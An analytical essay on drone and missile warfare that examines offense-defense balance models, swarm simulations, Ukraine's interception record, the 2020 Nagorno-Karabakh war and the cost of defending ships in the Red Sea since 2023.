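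With the defender's stock fixed at 100 interceptors, the results change like this as the attack grows:

| Attacking drones | Interceptors per drone | Expected hits | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 0.04 | 99.8% |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 96% |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 80% |
| 150 | Fewer than 1 | 70 | 53% |
| 200 | Fewer than 1 | 120 | 40% |

An attacker who sends 200 drones instead of 50 pays four times as much but gets sixty times as many hits, because the defender has nothing left to fire after the first 100 drones and every additional one hits. Small attacks on a well-stocked defense accomplish almost nothing, so an attacker who builds 50 drones a week may do better to save them for a month and launch them together. This works only if the defender can't also add interceptors during that month.

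The model overstates the defense's effectiveness by assuming that crews divide the targets perfectly, so that two of them never shoot at the same drone while another flies past. If a hundred interceptors each went after one of a hundred drones at random, about 37 drones would meet no interceptor, and the expected number of hits would be about 45 instead of 20. Preventing such duplication is a large part of the case for software that coordinates defenders. The model also understates the defense's effectiveness by allowing only one round of firing, with no chance to check the results and shoot again.

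### When both sides grow

The usual definitions of the offense-defense balance don't address what happens when both sides grow in proportion. When the fight grew from ten against ten to a hundred against a hundred, both sides spent ten times as much, so the ratio between their spending stayed the same. The defense still stopped 80 percent of the drones, but the ship took 20 hits instead of 2.

Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the balance between attack and defense by the ratio of the defender's investment to the attacker's. To get 2 hits, an attacker needs 10 drones against 10 interceptors, a ratio of 1. Against 100 interceptors it needs 50 drones, a ratio of 2. They count this as a shift toward the attacker, because five times as many drones can offset ten times as many interceptors.

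When an attacker wants to destroy a particular target, such as a warship, refinery or large power station, a few hits may be enough, so the number of hits matters much more than the share of drones stopped. Launching more drones therefore helps the attacker if the number of valuable targets stays the same, but the attacker gains no such advantage if targets increase in proportion. Suppose 10 drones attack one ship and 2 get through. If the numbers of drones and ships both increase tenfold and the defense stops the same share, each ship still takes an average of 2 hits, and the attacker still pays for 5 drones per hit.

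In other kinds of conflict, growth can help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly worthless because the attacker can go around it, so building the second half improves the defense much more than building the first half did.

The paper models a ground invasion on the same idea. Suppose a front has ten places where an attacker could break through, each side can fit only one brigade in each place, and an attacker loses two brigades for every defending brigade it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. With one brigade on each side, a tenth of a brigade guards each place. The attacker sends its brigade to one of them, loses a fifth of it, and gets 0.8 brigades through. With three brigades on each side, the attacker sends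 one to each of three places and gets a total of 1.2 through. With four on each side, it gets 0.8 through, and with five, none, because half a brigade at each place is enough to stop a full one. As both sides grow equally, the attacker gets more troops through at first, then fewer, and eventually none.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern, though other routes to it may exist:

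- A defender that covers a point as heavily as possible stops nearly everything there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point that heavily.
- With less investment, the attacker can find at least one point where it greatly outmatches the defender.
- The attack achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

They call the second condition "defensive saturation". This is nearly the opposite of the term's usual meaning, because here the defender fills the space.

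For missiles against missiles, the second condition probably fails. The points are the paths an attacking missile could take to the ship, and covering them all would require something like a solid wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible even with unlimited missiles, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and destroy each other. A ship would also run out of room for interceptors long before that. So they expect growth on both sides to keep favoring the attacker.

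They think the second condition could hold when drones defend against other drones, because the defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate closely, and attack one intruder after another. They call it "plausible but far from certain" that very large swarms would eventually favor the defender, and they note that this matters less if defenders end up relying mainly on guns or weapons that clear a whole area.

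They wrote this in 2019, when drone swarm attacks were still speculative, and the interceptor drones that followed differ from the ones they imagined. Most can't stay in the air for long, and most explode along with their target, so each one stops at most one intruder. This makes them similar to cheap, slow missiles, and the first formula may describe them better. Their low price still makes it easier for the defender to buy two or three for every attacking drone, which changes the ratio between the two sides rather than increasing both together.

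### Simulated swarms

Recent simulations let the defending drones fight more than once. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) simulates 50 drones attacking one valuable target, with 1 to 70 drones defending it. Drones on both sides can shoot each other, the attackers steer away from nearby defenders, and an optimizer chooses the defenders' flight paths to maximize the target's chance of survival.

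As defenders are added, the target's chance of survival stays close to zero and then climbs sharply to nearly one. When the attackers' weapons had 10 percent more range, the defenders needed about 52 or 65 drones for near-certain success, depending on how the model handled losses. When the defenders had the extra range, they needed 37 or 30. The chance probably climbs so sharply because survivors keep fighting. A side that gets slightly ahead faces fewer enemies, loses fewer drones, and pulls further ahead.

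A third version of the model put the number of defenders needed at 21 in both cases. In it, attackers kept swerving to avoid defenders that were almost certainly already destroyed, which Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding". The optimizer exploited this error by using destroyed drones as a fence. The result is a warning about force-size estimates from simulations, because the faulty model produced believable flight paths but would have led a planner to buy less than half the drones needed against longer-ranged attackers.

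The jump doesn't test Garfinkel and Dafoe's claim, though it looks a lot like the point at which their defender has filled the space. The simulation kept the number of attackers at 50 while adding defenders, so the ratio of attackers to defenders changed throughout. Under those conditions, the defense would eventually win in nearly any model.

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether larger battles favor first the attacker and then the defender, because it also varied the number of attackers, using 50, 75 and 100. The number of defenders needed rose in proportion, so neither side gained from a larger battle. This fits neither half of the pattern, though the range of attacker numbers may be too narrow to reveal it.

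Clark and colleagues' fitted formula implies that a defender needs about 1.65 drones per attacking drone when both sides have identical weapons, although some attackers still survive at that ratio on their curve. The defender needs more drones partly because the attackers dodge them on the way to the target. Numbers also matter more than firepower in this model, since doubling every defender's rate of fire reduces the number of defenders needed by only about a third.

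An ordinary Shahed can't shoot back, so a US Military Academy model of unarmed attackers may be more relevant to current defenses. In *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws*, Randow, Allaire and colleagues (2026) modeled a swarm flying past fixed weapons, reusable drones that chase the attackers, or both. With equal firepower, about 10 percent of the attackers survived the chasing drones, and about 55 percent survived the fixed weapons because they soon flew out of range. About 6 percent survived when both defenses were used.

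Each interceptor that destroys itself to stop a drone leaves the defense with one fewer. Randow and colleagues found that it can help to launch these interceptors early, when they have the most time to work, or to wait until fixed weapons have thinned the swarm. When the size of the attack is uncertain, waiting also keeps crews from using interceptors on drones that a gun would have stopped.

These models leave out much of what saturation overloads in a real defense. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026), for example, ignores altitude and assumes that a central coordinator always sees every drone and can send unlimited messages to all of its defending drones. This simulated defense can run out of drones but can never lose track of a target. Walton and colleagues, Clark and colleagues, and Randow and colleagues all caution that their numbers describe the models and would need to be checked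 against real equipment or combat.

### The record from Ukraine

Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine provide the largest set of real cases. Rázusová used Petro Ivaniuk's collection of Ukrainian air force reports, the same source CSIS used to estimate the cost of a Shahed strike, and grouped the reports by date into 907 attacks between 29 September 2022 and 4 April 2026. These attacks involved 87,041 drones, of which Ukraine destroyed 72 percent. Including drones that failed to reach their targets for other reasons, such as jamming or a breakdown, brings the total to 87 percent, which Rázusová calls the neutralization rate.

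Subtracting the neutralized drones from the launches in Rázusová's annual figures gives the number that Ukraine failed to stop:

| Year | Launched | Neutralized | Not neutralized | Share neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from 29 September) | 409 | 390 | 19 | 95% |
| 2023 | 3,107 | 2,607 | 500 | 84% |
| 2024 | 11,081 | 10,279 | 802 | 93% |
| 2025 | 54,796 | 47,227 | 7,569 | 86% |
| 2026 (to 4 April) | 17,648 | 15,514 | 2,134 | 88% |

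Between 2023 and 2025, the number of drones that Ukraine failed to stop rose fifteenfold, from about 500 to about 7,600, even though its neutralization rate was slightly higher in 2025. This is close to the step from ten against ten to a hundred against a hundred, because Ukraine's defenses grew almost as fast as Russia's attacks. If the defenses had stayed at their 2023 size, the neutralization rate should have collapsed. The damage still grew, because the number of power stations in Ukraine had not risen eighteenfold along with the attacks.

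Ukraine neutralized a smaller share of drones in 2025 than in 2024. If it had kept the 2024 rate, about 4,000 drones would have got through in 2025. The rate fell by less than seven percentage points, but that let another 3,600 through.

Rázusová also checked whether Ukraine did worse against larger attacks, dividing the attacks by size into four groups of roughly equal number. Ukraine destroyed an average of 88 percent of the drones in the smallest attacks, 76 percent in the next group and 65 percent in the third, where attacks averaged 92 drones. In the largest attacks, which averaged 245 drones, the average rose to 72 percent. Rázusová suggests that Ukraine may mobilize everything it has against an obviously huge attack but respond to a merely large one as it would on an ordinary night.

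In a regression on attack size alone, each additional 100 drones is associated with a destruction rate about 2 percentage points lower, a small but statistically significant difference. But Russia's attacks grew over time, so most of the large ones are recent, and much else changed over the same period. When Rázusová added the date to the regression, attack size was no longer significant, while the date still was. Together, size and date explain less than 7 percent of the variation in destruction rates between attacks.

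Part of the change over time may come from a change in record-keeping. On 8 July 2025, the data show 782 drones launched, 322 destroyed and another 423 that failed to reach their targets. On 6 September, they show 810 launched, 747 destroyed and none that failed in other ways. The destruction rate more than doubled, from 41 to 92 percent, but the neutralization rate, which counts both groups, fell from 95 to 92 percent. The reports probably began counting both groups as destroyed, since Ukraine's gunners are unlikely to have improved that much in two months while its jammers stopped working altogether. The "destroyed" and "neutralized" figures are also identical in the annual data for 2022, 2023 and 2026. The apparent recovery in the destruction rate, from 68 percent in 2025 to 88 percent in early 2026, is therefore very weak evidence that Ukraine was shooting down a larger share of drones.

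The neutralization rate is a more reliable guide, and it shows only faint signs of saturation. It averaged 90, 85, 84 and 88 percent across the four groups of attacks, from smallest to largest. But saturation happens in particular places, and these averages could hide it because the study counts drones across the whole country. Sixty drones converging on one city may overwhelm its defenses, even if three hundred spread over twenty regions would give no crew more than it can handle. Rázusová had no data on where the drones went, what they hit, or how many interceptors Ukraine used to stop them.

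Decoys make the official figures harder to interpret. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) puts 4,455 propeller-driven Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas in one category. The Gerbera is a cheap lookalike that only sometimes carries explosives, and the Parodiya is a decoy. Another 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds bring the total to 7,143. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives a much lower number for the same month. The two figures would be consistent if about a third of the 7,143 were lookalikes and decoys, roughly the share other sources report. Neither release gives a breakdown that would confirm this.

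A decoy that lands in a field distorts the rate whether it is counted as neutralized or as having got through. A real drone can also evade the defenses and then miss its target, so the 7,569 drones that Ukraine failed to neutralize in 2025 cannot all be counted as hits. The figure also comes from Ukraine's air force, which has reasons to present its performance well, though a steady bias would affect the level of the rate more than the trend.

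The type of drone now matters at least as much as the number. In the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jet-powered Shaheds and neutralized 91 percent of the other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones that got through meant that jets made up around 60 percent of launches but nearly 80 percent of the drones that weren't stopped. Over the whole month, Russia used 6,421 drones in its night attacks, and Ukraine stopped 82 percent of them (Owl Insight, 2026, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*). About 1,140 got through, or 38 a night, compared with about 21 a day in 2025. The increase came from both more launches per day and a lower interception rate.

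Nobody can run the same test on Russia's defenses, because its defense ministry doesn't publish how many drones Ukraine launched. The ministry reported destroying 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, according to Owl Insight. More than 800 got past if that was 95 percent of the drones launched, and about 2,800 if it was 85 percent. ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) reports that hundreds of drones in one night kept Russian air defenses busy for hours, and that some got through.

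## Destroying air defenses from above: Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan fought to take land, using drones to destroy Armenian air defenses and then to attack the tanks, guns and trucks they had been protecting. Russia's drones, by contrast, mostly try to get past Ukraine's air defenses to reach targets behind them. After 44 days of war, Armenia accepted a Russian-brokered deal under which it lost all seven districts around Nagorno-Karabakh that it had seized in the 1990s, Dawn reported.

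### How the campaign worked

An air defense crew usually has to switch on a radar to find an aircraft, and the radar's signal reveals its position. Azerbaijan exploited this with the Antonov An-2, a slow Soviet biplane best known as a crop duster. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that Azerbaijan had converted about sixty of them to fly by remote control. When Armenian radars tracked the biplanes, Azerbaijan located the radars and attacked them with loitering munitions and radar-homing missiles. Turkish jammers blinded many of the surviving radars.

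Azerbaijan could then use the Turkish TB2, a large reusable drone it had bought only months earlier. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* explains that TB2s flew too high for most of Armenia's defenses, which were largely obsolete Soviet systems. Hecht's *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (2022) adds that the short-range Strela-10 and Osa could engage something as small as a TB2 only at close range, while it could fire from up to 8 kilometers away. Armenia's longer-range missiles, including the S-300, were designed for bigger and faster aircraft, and their radars could hardly detect the drones.

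Only one Armenian system, the Russian-made Tor, seriously threatened both the TB2 and the loitering munitions, and Armenia apparently had just six. Azerbaijan watched one with a drone from a safe distance until the crew folded its antenna and drove it into a garage, where several loitering munitions hit and destroyed it.

Each launcher or radar that Azerbaijan destroyed made the next one easier to hit, because Armenia couldn't replace them quickly. Azerbaijan eventually had enough freedom in the air to use crewed aircraft too, which flew about 600 sorties.

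Most drone strikes hit targets behind the front line. Hecht finds that 38 percent of the drone kills with photographic evidence were artillery, 28 percent were trucks, and 22 percent were tanks and other armored vehicles. The drones also found targets for Azerbaijan's artillery. Armenian infantry in the trenches therefore lost much of their fire support, and reinforcements and ammunition had trouble reaching them.

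Armenia improved its defenses during the war. A Russian jamming system disrupted the drones for four days, according to CSIS, and Buk and Tor missiles probably shot down a few. But these systems were too few and arrived too late to change the outcome.

### What the loss count shows

Oryx (2020), a group of open-source researchers, listed only equipment losses visible in a photograph or video. The list has 1,676 Armenian items, including 255 tanks, and 243 Azerbaijani ones, including 62 tanks and two TB2s. It also includes 11 An-2s that are not counted in Azerbaijan's total.

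Oryx also notes which weapon destroyed each item, where the footage makes that clear. The totals in the table are sums of the individual entries for five kinds of Armenian equipment, so they differ slightly from the totals Oryx publishes.

| Armenian equipment | Destroyed | By TB2 | By loitering munition | By another or unknown weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 144 | 85 | 13 | 46 |
| Towed guns | 143 | 131 | 0 | 12 |
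| Rocket launchers | 75 | 61 | 11 | 3 |
| Air defense missile systems | 33 | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Radars | 14 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

TB2s and loitering munitions did different jobs. All 19 missile systems credited to TB2s were short-range Osas and Strela-10s. Wherever Oryx could identify what destroyed an S-300 launcher or a Tor, it was a loitering munition. A TB2 is too valuable to risk against a system that might shoot it down, so those targets were left to loitering munitions, which are destroyed when they strike anyway.

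The count probably overstates the drones' share of the damage. TB2s film their own strikes, artillery crews rarely film where their shells land, and Azerbaijan published only successes. TB2s also filmed some attacks by loitering munitions, so the split between the two is uncertain. Hecht counts 563 certain drone kills, 75 percent of all the destroyed equipment in the photographic record but only about 45 percent of what Azerbaijan's president claimed to have destroyed. That is about 13 kills a day, or 22 if drones also accounted for 75 percent of the president's total. Hecht doesn't consider either rate overwhelming.

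The official claims are even less reliable. Azerbaijan's defense ministry claimed 61 air defense targets by 7 October, then cut its total to 27 two days later. Calcara and colleagues write that drones destroyed around sixty air defense systems in the first phase of the war, which is close to the figure the ministry abandoned.

### What the ground troops did

Azerbaijan captured 796 of the 1,676 Armenian items on Oryx's list, including 103 tanks. Ground troops had to capture this equipment, although fear of drones may have led some crews to abandon their vehicles. Azerbaijan's first ground attacks failed repeatedly, and even after its troops broke through, they lost several more battles.

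The most important battle was for Shusha, a hilltop city whose fall led Armenia to accept terms. According to Calcara and colleagues, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers walked for five days through forests and ravines and climbed cliffs to reach it. Fog then kept the drones from attacking armored vehicles, so the roughly 2,000 Armenian defenders could use their tanks. The attackers fought them in the streets with rocket-propelled grenades and portable antitank missiles, supported by artillery. Azerbaijani infantry won this battle without drones overhead, but they might not have got that far without the drones, which had been destroying Armenian guns and supplies for weeks.

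Deaths were far more even than equipment losses. Azerbaijan admitted to at least 2,900 soldiers killed, against almost 4,000 Armenians dead or missing, by Hecht's count. *The casualties of war*, which compares deaths in 2020 with the trend of the previous five years, estimates about 3,400 excess deaths among people aged 15 to 49 in Azerbaijan, 2,800 in Armenia and 310 in Nagorno-Karabakh. The pandemic makes excess deaths harder to estimate, and the two sources differ on which side lost more people, but neither shows a gap close to the seven-to-one ratio in equipment losses. Armenia's army lost a large part of its equipment to drones, but many Azerbaijani soldiers still died in the advance.

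### The case for a drone revolution

Many observers thought drones had decided the war. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile defense expert whom Hecht quotes, called it "the first postmodern conflict" because uncrewed aircraft had worn down a conventional army until ground troops could simply move in. A German military research institute concluded that Germany's own forces would have stood little chance against an opponent equipped like Azerbaijan. The leader of the Karabakh Armenians acknowledged the drones' effect after the defeat, according to the Topchubashov Center, an Azerbaijani think tank.

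Calcara and colleagues find three claims in this literature:

- Drones help the attacker, because they are hard for air defenses to detect or cheap enough to overwhelm them.
- Drones help weak states and armed groups, because they provide some of the benefits of an air force without the expense.
- Drones make close combat unnecessary, because they can destroy the enemy from a distance.

Some of the evidence for the first claim is quite good. In July 2020, Armenia and Azerbaijan fought for four days, and an Armenian general said afterward that his army had shot down more than a dozen Israeli-made drones. In September the same defenses failed badly. Hecht writes that Azerbaijan's only change was adding the TB2. If so, the TB2 may explain the difference, since it could strike from outside the range of the guns and missiles that had worked against loitering munitions. But Hecht also suggests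 that Azerbaijan may have used few loitering munitions in July, and that this left the Armenians overconfident.

### Hiders and finders

Calcara and colleagues reject all three claims. Their theory adapts an idea from the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who studied how armies coped with the firepower of the First World War. Soldiers who crossed open ground in masses died, so armies learned to spread out, use cover, move in small units and combine infantry with artillery. Biddle calls these methods the "modern system" and argues that mastering them has mattered more to victory than newer weapons.

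According to Calcara and colleagues, guided missiles and better sensors have made it likely since the 1960s that an enemy can destroy anything it can find. Aircraft and air defenses must therefore each find the other while staying hidden, which the researchers call the hider-finder competition. An air defense crew gives itself away when it uses its radar, and a trench offers little protection from a guided weapon coming from above. An aircraft is even more vulnerable, because it stands out against an empty sky and can't survive much damage. Drones face the same dangers as other aircraft, so their success should depend on the relative skill and equipment of the two sides.

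The same types of drone that succeeded in Nagorno-Karabakh had suffered losses to better defenses in Libya and Syria, so the drones alone can't explain the result. They also didn't help the weaker side. Armenia and Azerbaijan each spent about $150 million on their militaries in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million. Azerbaijan also had Turkish equipment, advisers and operators. Armenia used few drones of its own and turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort. Close combat continued throughout the war, including at Shusha.

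Unlike the idea of a drone revolution, the theory explains why results varied between wars. But Karabakh is a weak test of which factor mattered most. Armenia had old missiles, too few of them, poorly trained crews and little jamming equipment, while Azerbaijan had Turkish help and favorable geography. All of these favored Azerbaijan, so the war can't show whether better skill would have saved Armenia without better equipment.

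Calcara and colleagues, like CSIS, blame Armenian troops for bunching together and moving in the open. Hecht doubts that spreading out and hiding would have protected them, because most of the terrain had no tall vegetation and drones found vehicles even under camouflage nets and in small woods. Troops who stay hidden also can't bring up reinforcements or counterattack. If Hecht is right, the methods that protected soldiers from artillery in 1918 are not enough, and a defender must also be able to shoot drones down.

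The war is also an imperfect test of whether drones help the weak, because Azerbaijan was much stronger than Armenia. But Azerbaijan couldn't afford an air force like that of Israel or the United States, which Hecht thinks would have done at least as well as the drones did. On this view, drones let Azerbaijan do what rich countries could already do. Hecht considers this a strategic revolution rather than a tactical one, because drones are cheaper, simpler and easier to obtain than crewed aircraft.

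Soldiers still had to fight at close range, so drones did not make infantry unnecessary. But drones could still have shifted the balance a long way toward the attacker, because the close fighting doesn't show how many more soldiers Azerbaijan would have needed without them.

### Can drones beat a modern air defense?

In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) ask the narrower question of whether drones can regularly defeat the best current air defenses, which link radars on the ground and in the air to fighters, guns and several kinds of missile. Armenia had no comparable system.

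People often say that drones are hard to detect because they are small, slow and low-flying. But a TB2's wingspan is 12 meters, longer than an F-16's. Size also matters less than it seems to, because the distance $R$ at which a radar can detect an aircraft grows only with the fourth root of its radar cross section $\sigma$, a measure of how strongly it reflects the signal:

$$R \propto \sigma^{1/4}$$

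A radar that can detect a fighter jet 300 km away could detect a drone with a tenth of the jet's radar cross section about 169 km away. The jet, flying at 900 km/h, would give defenders 20 minutes of warning, while a drone cruising at about 130 km/h, like the TB2, would give them 78. This assumes the radar doesn't filter out the drone. Many radars filter out slow objects to exclude things like birds and cars, but Calcara and colleagues point out that defenders can change those filters. Defenders can also detect low-flying drones from farther away by putting radars on masts, mountains or aircraft.

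Future drones could be stealthy, but stealth requires precise design, expensive manufacturing and careful maintenance, so a stealthy drone would lose much of its price advantage. Attackers could also send drones in large numbers. The paper notes that defenders have jammers, which don't run out of ammunition, and guns that fire clouds of metal pellets. It doesn't conclude that these would be enough, and concedes that "mass might very well yield an offensive advantage". It criticizes earlier writers for ignoring how technology would also help defenders.

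The early months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine support the paper's case about large drones. Ukraine supposedly had 20 TB2s, and Russia shot down eight or nine of them in the first part of the war. A Ukrainian pilot said in 2022 that the drones were very useful in the first days but almost useless once Russia had organized its air defenses.

The paper is much less informative about cheap drones, because it covers only armed drones with a maximum takeoff weight above 600 kg. A TB2 is just over that limit at about 700 kg, while a Shahed weighs about 200 kg and a Harop even less. Calcara and colleagues exclude the smallest drones because, they argue, short range and small payloads limit them to tactical effects. They also don't examine drones used as decoys or to home in on radars. Their conclusion therefore doesn't cover the An-2 decoys and loitering munitions that opened the way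 for the TB2s in Karabakh, or nearly all the drones that Russia and Ukraine now launch.

The paper also does not measure the balance by cost, on the grounds that this is too hard to do well, but most countries can't afford the kind of defense it describes. A weapon that fails against the best air defenses but beats ordinary ones could still help attackers in many wars.

### Affordable airpower, in small numbers

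Unlike a Shahed, which is lost on every mission, a TB2 can be reused, so its cost per target depends on how many targets it destroys before the enemy shoots it down. Suppose a TB2 costs $5 million. Excluding munitions, that is $100,000 per target if it destroys 50 targets, but $2.5 million if it destroys only two. Azerbaijan's confirmed loss of two TB2s suggests that its campaign was much closer to the first case.

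Azerbaijan's loitering munitions were one-way weapons, but it had few by current standards. Calcara and colleagues list 240 across four models, about as many drones as Russia sends in one large attack on Ukraine. According to Hecht, Azerbaijan also never used swarms. The war is therefore evidence of what a middle-income country can do with a small fleet of good drones against weak defenses, but it provides little evidence of what happens when factories produce thousands of drones.

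Scholars still disagree about whether drones have revolutionized warfare. *Military technology and revolutions in warfare* (2023) introduces a set of papers debating the question and leaves the conclusion to readers. *Game-Changing Drones?*, a handbook chapter on wars from Libya to Ukraine, emphasizes the outside help armies receive in getting and using drones, which fits Turkey's role in Karabakh.

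Some later researchers expect that whether drones are decisive depends on the kind of war, what each side wants, and which drones it has. In a large war between two industrialized armies, drones are one weapon among many. They may matter more where both sides have less equipment, or where one side is fighting for limited aims and can give up. In 2021, Tigrayan forces had come within about 80 miles of Ethiopia's capital when the government acquired large armed drones, attacked the Tigrayans' supply lines and drove them back. This is consistent with Calcara and colleagues' view that drones can strengthen governments rather than their weaker opponents, but hard to reconcile with the view that drones add only a little to what an army could already do.

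Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth (2026) have since taken up the question for Ukraine in *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution*, asking whether drones amount to a revolution in how armies fight or something broader. Most drones in that war are too small to fall within the limits Calcara and colleagues set in 2022.

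## Ships, missiles and trade: the Red Sea since 2023

The short sea route between Asia and Europe runs through the Red Sea, between the Suez Canal in the north and the Bab el-Mandeb strait in the south, where Yemen is about 30 km from Africa. About 10 percent of the world's seaborne trade passed through the Red Sea in 2023, according to CSIS. The Houthis have tried to keep some of that trade out, which they can do by scaring shipowners away, without defeating the US Navy.

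In November 2023 the Houthis announced that they would target Israeli ships because of Israel's attacks in Gaza. On 19 November their fighters landed by helicopter on the car carrier *Galaxy Leader* and captured the ship and its 25 crew members. The Houthis later broadened their criteria, and owners could no longer be sure which ships were safe (MarineLink, *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound*, 2026). By March 2025 the Pentagon had counted 145 attacks on merchant ships and 174 on American warships.

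### What did the damage

The Houthis used one-way attack drones, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and uncrewed boats packed with explosives. No reliable public breakdown of all the attacks by weapon exists, but drones made up most of the weapons in some large attacks. On 9 January 2024, the night of the $17 million defense that Shiffer describes, US Central Command counted 18 drones, two cruise missiles and one ballistic missile, slightly fewer weapons than Shiffer counted.

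The worst damage of 2024 and 2025 came mostly from the other weapons:

| Ship | Date | Weapons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubymar* | February 2024 | Ballistic missile | Sank about two weeks later |
| *True Confidence* | March 2024 | Ballistic missile | Three dead, ship abandoned |
| *Tutor* | June 2024 | Uncrewed boat, then a weapon from the air | One dead, ship sank |
| *Sounion* | August 2024 | Gunfire and projectiles, then explosives set on board | Burned for weeks, later salvaged |
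| *Magic Seas* | July 2025 | Gunfire, grenades and uncrewed boats, then explosives set on board | Sank |
| *Eternity C* | July 2025 | Uncrewed boats and grenades | At least four dead, ship sank |
| *Minervagracht* | September 2025 | Cruise missile | One dead, ship abandoned |

Flying drones hit ships but don't appear to have sunk any. One struck the bulk carrier *Genco Picardy* in January 2024 and started a fire, but the crew put it out and the ship sailed on. A Shahed's small warhead usually explodes well above the waterline of a large steel ship. An uncrewed boat explodes at the waterline and lets water in, and an anti-ship ballistic missile carries a far heavier warhead at several times the speed of sound.

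Ships also move. A drone flying at 180 km/h takes 67 minutes to cover 200 km, and in that time a ship traveling at 15 knots sails about 31 km. The basic Shahed can't follow a moving target, so it would miss unless an operator corrected its course or it carried a camera or another sensor. Anti-ship missiles arrive sooner and usually have a sensor to find the ship at the end of the flight.

In July 2025 the Houthis sank two ships using even simpler methods. Men in small boats shot at the *Magic Seas* with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades before uncrewed boats hit it. All 22 people on board escaped, and the Houthis then boarded the ship, blew holes in it and filmed it sinking. They attacked the *Eternity C* the next day, continued until it sank, and took some of the survivors captive. Neither ship had a naval escort, and a single warship nearby might have stopped men in speedboats. These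 cases weaken the argument that flying drones are effective at sinking ships, but not the argument for cheap weapons in general, because the uncrewed boats were also cheap and precise.

### Why warships fired $2 million missiles at drones

The need to protect a much more expensive ship only partly explains firing an expensive missile, since a cheaper weapon would have been even better if it had worked. Wes Rumbaugh of CSIS gives two practical reasons why a cheaper weapon often wouldn't have worked, and a third follows from what happened to USS *Gravely*.

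American warships were guarding an area as well as themselves. The Navy lists the SM-2 missile's range as up to 90 nautical miles, or about 170 km. The Phalanx, the rapid-fire gun that serves as a ship's last defense, is effective only to about a mile, so a destroyer can't use it to protect a tanker 15 km away. Shorter-range missiles fall between the two, but halving a weapon's range quarters the area it covers, so guarding the same stretch of sea would take four times as many ships.

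The second reason is that a destroyer can use only the weapons it loaded before sailing. An American destroyer has 90 or 96 launch cells, some of which hold missiles for attacking land targets, and in practice it has to return to port to refill them. Commanders load the cells for the worst threat they might face, because a ship that can't stop a ballistic missile may not survive one. The Houthis had ballistic missiles, so the ships carried expensive interceptors, though on many days they faced only drones.

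Waiting for a cheap shot is also dangerous. A ship's radar can't see past the horizon, and the distance $d$ in kilometers at which it can first detect a low-flying object is roughly

$$d \approx 4.1\left(\sqrt{h_r} + \sqrt{h_t}\right)$$

where $h_r$ is the height of the radar in meters and $h_t$ is the height of the target. A radar 16 meters above the water could see a drone flying at 49 meters from about 45 km away. At 180 km/h, the drone would need 15 minutes to arrive. A cruise missile skimming along at 9 meters would come into view at about 29 km and, at 900 km/h, arrive in less than two minutes. Aircraft with radars can give more warning, but a ship can't count on having one overhead.

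At that speed, the Houthi cruise missile that the *Gravely*'s Phalanx gun shot down about a mile away on 30 January 2024 would have been a little over six seconds from the ship. If the gun had missed or jammed, the crew would have had no time to try anything else, and even shooting a missile down at that distance can shower a ship with debris.

But the *Gravely* was facing a cruise missile, and a drone takes 32 seconds to fly the same mile. The episode is therefore a better argument for shooting early at missiles than at drones. It may be reasonable to use a gun against a single drone in clear weather, but not against several arriving together, especially if a cruise missile could appear over the horizon while the gun is firing at them.

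In January 2025 the US Navy said its ships had fired 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s, 160 shells from five-inch guns, and 20 missiles of two other types in the Red Sea fighting since late 2023. At Schuh's prices, the SM-2s cost about $264 million and the SM-6s $344 million, together a little over $600 million.

People often quote a higher figure of $1 billion, which comes from Carlos Del Toro, then secretary of the Navy. He told senators in April 2024 that the service had countered more than 130 attacks and needed to replace nearly $1 billion of munitions. His figure is larger even though he gave it nine months before the Navy published its count of interceptors, so it probably includes bombs and missiles that American forces fired at Yemen. The aircraft carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower* and its escorts alone used 135 Tomahawk cruise missiles and about 420 other weapons against targets on the surface, compared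 with 155 SM-series interceptors. The $1 billion is a fair estimate of the cost of all munitions used in the early campaign, but not of the cost of interceptions alone.

Defending ships month after month led to other losses. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 fighter by mistake, hours after the ships in its group fought off Houthi drones and missiles. Both aviators ejected and survived.

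### Cheaper shots

Guns were the first alternative, because the ships already had them. A five-inch shell costs a few thousand dollars at most, and crews fired 160 of them by the Navy's count. In March 2024 a French naval helicopter flew alongside a Houthi drone and shot it down with a machine gun. Excluding the cost of the flight, that may have been the cheapest interception of the campaign.

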